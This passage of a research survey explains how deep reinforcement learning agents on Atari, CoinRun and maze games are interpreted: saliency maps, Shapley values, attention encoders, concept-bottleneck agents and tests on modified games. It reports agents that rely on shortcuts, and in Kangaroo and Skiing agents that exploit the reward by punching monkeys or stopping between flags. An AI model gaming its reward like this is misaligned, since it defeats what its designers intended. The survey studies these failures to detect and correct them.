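Here π(I) is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. Repeating the calculation across the frame produces the map.

Suppose there are two actions, with scores of 3 and 1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 2, so the agent now prefers the other action, and S = ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5. Blurring the points display lowers both scores by 2, so S = ½(2² + 2²) = 4. The display is brighter on the map than the ball, even though blurring the display doesn't change which action the agent prefers.

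Object masking hides whole objects. A program finds them by comparing the frame with stored templates, paints one over in the background colour, and records

Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where Q is the network's estimate of the return from action a. The result is a score for something with a name, such as an enemy, but someone has to supply a template for every object that might matter.

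### Shapley values

When features work together, removing them one at a time can give scores that add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose an agent fires exactly when its gun is loaded and an enemy is near, and both are true now. Making either one false cuts the probability of firing from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although making both false would also lower the probability by only 1.

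Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. Let v(C) be the probability of the action when only the features in the set C are known, averaged over the situations that agree with them. With n features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

summed over every set C that leaves out i. This is the average effect of learning feature i, over all the orders in which one could learn the features. If each condition in the example holds half the time, independently of the other, then v is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with one feature known and 1 with both. Each feature gets ½(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375. Together they account for 0.75, exactly the rise from 0.25 to 1.

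In reinforcement learning, v could measure an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, or a prediction of the outcome. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these three, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats them in one framework. The distinction matters because, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out, Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions but not how well it performs, and those for a value function explain neither. Hiding a feature from the value function changes the prediction, but the policy still receives every feature. For example, a clock can help predict how many more points an agent will score even if it has no effect on how the agent plays. Explaining performance requires hiding the feature from the policy and measuring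 the change in return.

The formula covers 2ⁿ sets of features, too many to compute for the 28,224 numbers in an Atari input. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) therefore applied it to 16 numbers from an encoder. For Ms. Pac-Man, they sorted the attributions into nine clusters, one per action, and found 36 points on the boundaries between clusters. They used the trained policy to label each point with an action, then fitted decision trees and other simple models to these labels. One of the rules checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Anyone can follow that rule, but nobody has said what feature 12 means, so the attributions are no more readable than the latent vector they describe. Qian and Zhao also asked people to work out the agent's action from such rules, but this takes only arithmetic and doesn't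 require knowing what the features mean.

### Forty-six claims and three case studies

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, making 46 claims in total. For every claim, the researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and for 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three. For one, they collected more maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, they changed what was on the screen, for instance by adding a pellet to Ms. Pac-Man to see whether the agent had memorised its route. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

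Atrey and colleagues restated such claims in a testable form, in which certain objects are bright on the map because the agent has learned a representation that leads to a particular behaviour. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets experimenters set any part of the game's state. Moving an object in Toybox produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring a patch can produce an image that the game would never show. They trained agents on two games and made gradient, blur and object maps for each test.

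The best-known claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks, which let the ball reach the top rows. Many people had concluded this, and in one frame the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If aiming explained the brightness, it should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters moved the bricks. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and mirroring the scene, but neither restored the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it was not evidence of a general skill. The test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

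In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. One possible reason was that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

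These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the score's saliency stayed nearly the same as in normal play throughout. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward the most.

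In the remaining case, Amidar's enemies seemed to grow brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. If it had, distance and saliency should have a clear negative correlation. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 on object maps. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. Blur maps fitted the hypothesis better in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but after the enemies had been moved, only one of the five still showed a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak.

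Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. In their view, researchers can use a map to form hypotheses but have to test them with experiments on the game. We can't infer from their tests how often map-based explanations fail, because they chose three hypotheses about unusual, interesting or popular behaviour.

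### Testing the maps themselves

People can't judge a saliency map's accuracy by looking at it. Researchers found a Pong agent that relied on the wrong feature even though its maps looked sensible. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) instead measured how well five methods reflected the networks they were meant to explain, using 1,000 frames from each of four games.

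One test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Maps from the 2018 blur method changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the action. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's score instead of all the scores, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. This result supports the objection illustrated by the points display above.

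The other test begins with a completely hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, brightest on the map first. If the map is accurate, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues hid pixels with either black or random noise. They measured both Q and the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's general value. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

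| Map | Q, black | Q, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur (2018 method) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA (specific to the chosen action) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The map made with black patches was the best at predicting Q when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. With grey patches, the pattern reversed. The noise result rose to 2.98, and the black result fell to about the level of a random map. So these maps show how sensitive the network is to one kind of change, and may be of little use for predicting its sensitivity to others.

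The difference between Q and advantage is easier to interpret. In the examples that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the points display, while the other methods regularly did. The points total can help predict future reward without helping to choose between left and right. A person reading a map of Q could easily mistake a feature that predicts reward for one that guides the choice of action.

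In later work, the results still depend on how the test is designed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that such tests remain sensitive to the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them, and which output the test measures.

### Following saliency through training

Another response to Atrey's criticism is to turn the maps into numbers and check those numbers against behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over a set of frames X:

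h(o) = (1/|X|) · Σ S(p, x), summed over all frames x in X and all pixels p in object o

They call the result an attention profile, although the networks have no attention mechanism. They use the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from a change in the network.

Their main maps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards through the layers. A unit i receives

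R(i) = Σ [q(i, j) / Σ q(k, j)] · R(j)

where the outer sum runs over the units j in the next layer, the inner sum runs over all the units k that feed into j, and q(i, j) measures how much i contributed to j. The formula for h above is the simpler version that they used to repeat the main results with gradient and blur maps. The main version also weights the maps by how relevant each unit in the last hidden layer is to the output.

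One study compared ten Breakout agents for each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, saliency moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle in all four groups, before the agents' rewards improved noticeably. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60 percent of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, which learn from a stored buffer of past experience, but about 20 percent in agents trained with PPO or A2C, which learn from recent experience.

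As this difference predicted, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training when the bricks changed colour, while PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and score display had no measurable effect on any group. QR-DQN agents normally scored about 400, like PPO and A2C agents, so the weakness was not visible in their ordinary scores.

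The algorithms differ in many ways, so a further experiment varied only the buffer size. In DQN agents, larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 percent, and agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls. When the second ball earned a reward each time the paddle hit it, it received more saliency than the first. When it earned nothing, the first ball received more, but the second still received some. The experimenters then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball. The agents most often went for the ball with more saliency, though those trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes chased it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the preference.

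In another task, a simulated arm with 26 muscles pressed coloured buttons on instruction. Its policy relied more on the arm's own joint and muscle readings than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. In new agents trained with moving buttons, the buttons received significantly more saliency. But these agents were also much less skilled, with an average reward of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the original task. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

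These studies come closer to what Atrey and colleagues asked for, because most of them pair a map with a test of behaviour. They still depend on a list of objects chosen in advance. A profile can show the ball's share and the paddle's share, but not the distance between them, which may be what the policy uses.

### Should a map explain the action or the reward?

All the pixel maps above are meant to show what changes the network's output. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learns to earn reward, not to produce particular actions. Suppose a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, but a method that has to preserve the exact action may highlight details that affect only the last 0.03. They also imagine two tasks in which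 an agent moves right from the same position, once to catch a ball and once to avoid one. A method that matches the action gives the same map for both tasks, though the purpose differs.

Their remedy trains a second network to produce a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The fixed policy sees the masked image s · m and chooses an action ã. The mask network is trained to maximise

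−[R(s, a) − R(s, ã)]² − α · ‖m‖₁

where a is the policy's action on the full image and R is the environment's reward. The first term asks for the same reward, and the second favours masks that reveal little. Without the second term, the network could simply reveal everything. Ordinary gradients can't pass through an unknown reward function, so PPO trains the mask network, and the policy under study never changes.

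As a check, Yang and colleagues let the policy play Atari games while seeing only what each method's mask revealed:

| Game | Matching reward | Matching actions | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Matching reward did about as well as matching actions, so these games give little reason to prefer one to the other. The difference was clearer in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Matching actions highlighted the left white, middle yellow and right white lines, while matching reward usually highlighted only the right white line. Removing the yellow line hardly affected the car's return, removing the left line reduced it slightly, and removing the right line reduced it sharply.

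Yang and colleagues call the yellow line redundant. They trained a policy on roads without it, and matching actions still highlighted the line when it appeared. A network can respond to something that was absent from training, so this does not prove that the attribution is false, as they claim. Their other results suggest that the line helps the masked policy reproduce the exact steering. If so, the saliency map correctly highlights something that affects the action, even though the reward does not depend on it.

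Matching reward also has a weakness when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36 percent of steps have a non-zero reward. On most of the others, any action earns zero, so a mask could hide the ball without penalty. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, which should reduce the problem, but they show its maps only for driving. They also accept that matching reward and matching actions can complement each other, since maps that match actions help people predict what an agent will do. A safety reviewer may care about a feature that changes the steering even if it never affected reward during training.

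### Building attention into the encoder

The methods so far explain a finished network. A designer can instead build an encoder that computes its own map and uses it to weight the image. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, divide the image into patches, turn each patch into a feature vector z(i), and use two small layers to give it a score e(i). The weights are

α(i) = exp(e(i)) / Σ exp(e(k)), summed over all patches k

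and the rest of the network receives α(i) · z(i). Because the weights add up to 1, raising one lowers the others. Reward trains them along with everything else.

The main change from earlier designs is that the patches don't overlap. In an ordinary convolutional encoder, neighbouring filters cover some of the same pixels, so one object can appear in several places in the output. Stretching an attention map from that output back to the size of the screen can then put the bright spots beside the objects. Separate patches keep each attention weight tied to one part of the screen but make learning less efficient, so Pham and Cangelosi add ordinary overlapping layers after the attention step.

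They trained four designs on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each, and scaled the scores so that 100 percent is human level. The published table labels the larger figures as medians and the smaller ones as means. These labels are probably swapped, because a few games with enormous scores usually raise the mean far above the median. With the labels corrected, the results are:

| Encoder | Mean score | Median score |
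|---|---|---|
| Standard, without attention | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping filters with attention | 955% | 146% |
| Separate patches and attention only | 896% | 134% |
| Separate patches, attention, then overlapping layers | 944% | 157% |

Adding attention did not lower scores overall, and the full design had the highest median. The differences are modest, though, and the table does not show how much scores varied between training runs. The result for patches alone supports the claim that the later overlapping layers help learning.

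The evidence that the masks are easy to read is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi report clear, accurate masks in all 57 games and show examples in which an earlier attention-based agent's masks were displaced or hard to interpret. But they relied on their own judgment of the masks, without a study of other viewers, and they note that no standard measure exists. The masks also blurred when an agent got stuck doing nothing, and Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training for games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

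A sharp mask in the right place still doesn't prove that the policy ignores the dark areas. The formula never gives a patch a weight of exactly zero, so if a patch has a weight of 0.001 and a later layer multiplies its features by 1,000, the patch can affect the action as much as a bright one. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the patch's contents and see whether the agent acts differently.

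## How have agents been caught relying on the wrong feature?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts good actions during training but fails when conditions change. An agent that uses one can score well and have a sensible-looking saliency map, because the shortcut and the right feature nearly always predict the same action in ordinary play. Researchers have caught such agents by changing the environment so that the two features predict different actions.

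### Why the opponent's paddle is enough in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded positions over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well while largely ignoring the ball. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. An estimate based only on the opponent's paddle would then typically be wrong by

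45 · √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be up to about 8 pixels off centre and still return the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

The pixel-trained agents showed no sign of a problem. They averaged 16.4 points out of 21, and their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a player who tracks the ball and aims it past the opponent.

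### Agents built from objects and relations

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while studying agents of their own design, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents). A SCoBot is a concept bottleneck policy with three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations from that list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
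3. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, chooses the action. After PPO has trained the network, a method related to DAgger copies it into a decision tree.

A person can delete any object, property, relation or action before training. The experimenters called agents with such deletions "guided", and gave some of them extra rewards as well. They trained guided and unguided SCoBots and ordinary pixel agents on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames each and from three random starting points:

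| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The unguided SCoBots matched or beat the pixel agents in every game except Freeway, where the gap was small. But the pixel agents scored well below what they can reach. On an older version of the games, with different training settings, the same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The table is good evidence that a policy can play these games from named objects, but weaker evidence that it plays as well as it would from pixels.

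### Hiding the opponent

In one Pong position the experimenters examined, the unguided SCoBot's tree chose its action by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led them to look at how the opponent moves and then test the agents on two modified versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its position no longer shows where the approaching ball is.

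In NoEnemy, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play. For the pixel agents, this result alone does not prove that they relied on the enemy's paddle, because a screen with one paddle looks unlike anything in training and might confuse even a network that tracks the ball. LazyEnemy is the better test because every object is still on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues describe a simple repair, which is to delete the opponent from the distance relation so that the agent can't compare the two paddles. In the experiment they went further and deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which removes every relation involving it. A SCoBot trained without the opponent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play NoEnemy. It won points with steep shots that are hard for the opponent to catch, so playing well doesn't require seeing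 the opponent.

They also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The reward also sped up early learning, since an untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

### When the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. The pixel agents and unguided SCoBots instead learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor, which earns more points, and never completed the level. The guided SCoBots, which earned an extra reward for moving towards the joey, completed it.

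The Kangaroo agents' fault differs from that of the Pong agents, which pursued the right goal using an unreliable feature, because the Kangaroo agents were maximising the reward they had been given. The bottleneck also contributed less to the repair. Calculating the extra reward requires object positions, but a pixel agent could have been trained on the same reward. The experiment did not include such an agent.

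Rewards based on readable features can go wrong too. In Skiing, an agent rewarded for being close to the next pair of flags stopped between them, so the experimenters had to add a reward for speed.

### What SCoBots leave unexplained

In the main experiments, a tool called OCAtari read the object positions from the console's memory, so SCoBots replaced the learned encoder rather than explaining one. The decision tree is direct evidence about the SCoBot's choices, but it only suggested what the pixel agents might be doing. Testing that required the modified games.

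To test whether the design could tolerate a realistic object detector, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss objects 5 percent of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as agents trained without them in every game except Kangaroo. The test used the neural networks before they were copied into trees, so it doesn't show how well the trees would perform with the same errors.

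Trees also depend more than neural networks on the list of relations. When the experimenters removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one. Unlike a network, a tree that tests one number at a time cannot subtract one position from another.

### Tests on modified Atari games since 2025

The modified versions of Pong come from *HackAtari* (2024), which began with 50 variations on 16 games and later grew to more than 224 on 33 games. The tool overwrites the console's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, it resets the opponent's paddle to its previous position whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

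Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used these tools to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. These are the Pong scores:

| Algorithm | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
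| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Only IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, kept most of its score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues think the likely reason is its training method, including how it collects experience and its smoother policy updates. But IMPALA also used a more complex network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. IMPALA was not robust in general, since it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used for a comparison with people.

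The PPO agents' results in other games show how specific the failures can be. In Breakout, the average score was 391 in the original game and 413 with all the bricks coloured red, but 4 when the paddle and ball were red. In Boxing, colouring the agent's boxer red cut the score from 99 to −1. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping every car cut the score from 31 to about 8. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys and falling coconuts cut the score from 13,525 to zero, presumably because the agent earned its points by punching monkeys.

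A lower score might only mean that the new version is harder. To check this, the experimenters recruited about 130 non-expert players, let each practise one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, and then tested them on the original and one variation. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze.

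Agents that received objects instead of pixels coped better with changes to the games on average. Colour changes barely affected them, and SCoBots had the smallest overall performance drop of any agent tested, about 20 percent. Their drop was under 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused the object-based agents' performance to drop sharply.

Named objects do not prevent the Pong shortcut, though. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on the original game with different inputs:

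| Input | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale frames | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Frames with the background removed | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of objects and their properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

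The agent with the most readable input did worst, losing every point in LazyEnemy. When the input is a list, an agent can use the opponent's height as easily as the ball's. Readable inputs helped Delfosse and colleagues notice the shortcut and remove it, but an agent given the same kind of input without guidance will still learn to rely on it.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues conclude that fixing the Pong problem doesn't require a symbolic description of the objects. They suggest that masked images work because convolutional filters combine nearby pixels, which favours the ball as it nears the agent's paddle over the distant opponent. But the agent that sees ordinary frames has the same kind of filters, and Pong's background is almost blank, so it isn't clear why removing the background helps so much. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the 95 percent interval for the LazyEnemy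 score with white boxes runs from −2 to 20.

Masking also failed in River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river. Removing the background hides the river. Agents with masked images scored about 8,000 on the original course but below 3,000 when the river's course changed. The agent with ordinary frames fell only from 7,849 to 6,689.

### A coin that was always at the end of the level

The Pong opponent and the ball were almost perfectly correlated. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which the correlation was exact. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels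 learned to play well. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Although the 100,000 training levels varied in almost every other way, going to the coin and going right led to the same place in all of them, so reward could not favour going to the coin. Varying the coin's position in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere at test time.

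In a similar maze experiment, agents needed much more varied training to stop relying on location. Agents trained with cheese in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and they continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. The agent whose "cheese channels" Mini and colleagues edited came from this line of work. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line were given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so they had learned the colour more than the shape.

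Before the coin was moved, a probe for its position would not have settled whether the agent had the CoinRun problem, because the probe could have succeeded by detecting the end wall.

Saliency maps would have given a useful hint. Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the value function, in which the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. They concluded that the wall seemed more important but that the coin might still matter. They also compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no detectable difference.

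Both checks could have been done before the agent failed, but they examine the value function, not the policy. To see whether the two had learned the same thing, the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Someone who inspected only the value function would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

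A policy with named inputs might have been easier to check. If a decision tree tested the distance to the end wall but never the distance to the coin, a reader could have spotted the problem without running a new level. That would work only if both distances were among the named inputs and the tree used one of them directly.

### Breaking the correlation and measuring the loss

The Pong and CoinRun experiments followed the same procedure. The experimenters named a feature that the agent might be using instead of the right one, built a version of the environment in which the two came apart, and ran the trained agent there without further training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues measure the resulting loss as

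change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and modified games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and −1 means that the agent now does no better than random play. If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent's fall from 18 to −15 gives

(5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7 ≈ −0.85

so it lost about 85 percent of its advantage over random play.

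The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In a replication reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, which would look like partial success without a baseline. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because an agent moving through a level often runs into the coin by accident. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

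The modified environment also has to be a fair test. The study with human players is one check. Another is to train new agents on the modified game and see whether they can master it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues report that agents trained on the variations in earlier *HackAtari* experiments showed no loss of performance. A further control would change the picture by a similar amount without breaking the correlation, for example by recolouring the Pong opponent while it still follows the ball. If that also ruined the agent's play, unfamiliar images would be a better explanation than a shortcut.

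Newer tools make such tests much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, so a PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour. Experimenters can change the rules directly in the code, including things that *HackAtari* could not change, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. In tests on 15 games, PPO agents lost performance under most modifications, even ones that made the game simpler. But agents trained on the original Atari games can't be tested this way, because small differences between the two systems are enough to disrupt a trained policy.

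*JAXtari* also warns that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. Even a clear drop shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. When the CoinRun agents ran past the coin, they could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, and only the second experiment, with the permeable wall, distinguished the two.

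## Do encoders develop readable features without being made to?

An encoder can develop readable features even if nobody designed it to. The best-known evidence comes from the platform game CoinRun. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues used reward alone to train a PPO agent on the game for about 2 billion steps, then searched its convolutional layers for features that a person could name.

### Objects in a CoinRun agent's third layer

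The agent received one 64-by-64 colour image at each step and had no memory, so the game showed the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the top-left corner of the image. The network had five convolutional layers, and the third, which had 32 channels, was by far the easiest to interpret.

Hilton and colleagues first measured how each activation in that layer affected the value function, which in CoinRun estimates the agent's chance of completing the level. A gradient at the current activations can mislead if an activation's effect changes with its size. They therefore averaged the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations a:

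attribution(i) = a(i) × average of ∂V/∂a(i) between 0 and a

The attributions add up to V(a) − V(0), where V(0) is the value when all of the layer's activations are zero. A positive attribution usually marks something that improves the agent's prospects, such as a coin, and a negative one usually marks something that worsens them, such as an enemy.

The next step was to group the channels. Hilton and colleagues put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates such a table as the product of two smaller ones,

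M ≈ U · F

in which no entry is negative. Each row of F is a feature, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and U gives the strength of each feature at each position. Features can add to one another but never cancel, so each one tends to pick out a single kind of object. Attributions themselves can be negative, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts before factorizing. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels.

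They named each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left. Others were less specific, such as a coin feature that also responded to the shaded square in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed.

The features helped explain the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of the buzzsaw, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit it. In another level, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for one step because a yellow-brown curve in the background looked like a coin.

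### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

To test whether the agent used these features, Hilton and colleagues removed them one at a time. If v is a feature's direction and h the activations at one position, the next layer receives

h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) · v

which contains nothing along v. They made the change permanent by editing the next layer's weights, then ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

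| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is good causal evidence because the experimenters predicted which objects each edited agent would hit. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the small rise for enemies moving right.

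The last row shows how an agent does when it cannot see buzzsaws at all. Removing the feature took the agent only

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent of the way there. Repeating the edit got to about 50 percent before it damaged other abilities. The network must therefore detect buzzsaws in other ways too, as the maze agent tracked cheese outside its 11 cheese channels. Someone who read only the buzzsaw feature would miss much of what the agent responds to.

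A readable feature can also leave the agent's goal unclear. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 points at the end of a level, where the coin and a long wall appear together. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same prediction with different attributions.

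### More training levels, more readable features

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in agents trained on many levels. An agent trained on 100 fixed levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each one, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that an agent usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as features for objects, if and only if its training environment varies enough in that respect.

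The reasoning is that an agent trained on little variety can succeed by memorising, and memorised details seldom match anything a person would name. Greater variety makes memorising harder and favours features that work in new situations. CoinRun fits this account. The game generates a new arrangement of objects for each level, and the readable features represented objects. But it uses only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours.

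To test the idea, they trained two agents at each of seven levels of variety. Two researchers then independently scored eight features per agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
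| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

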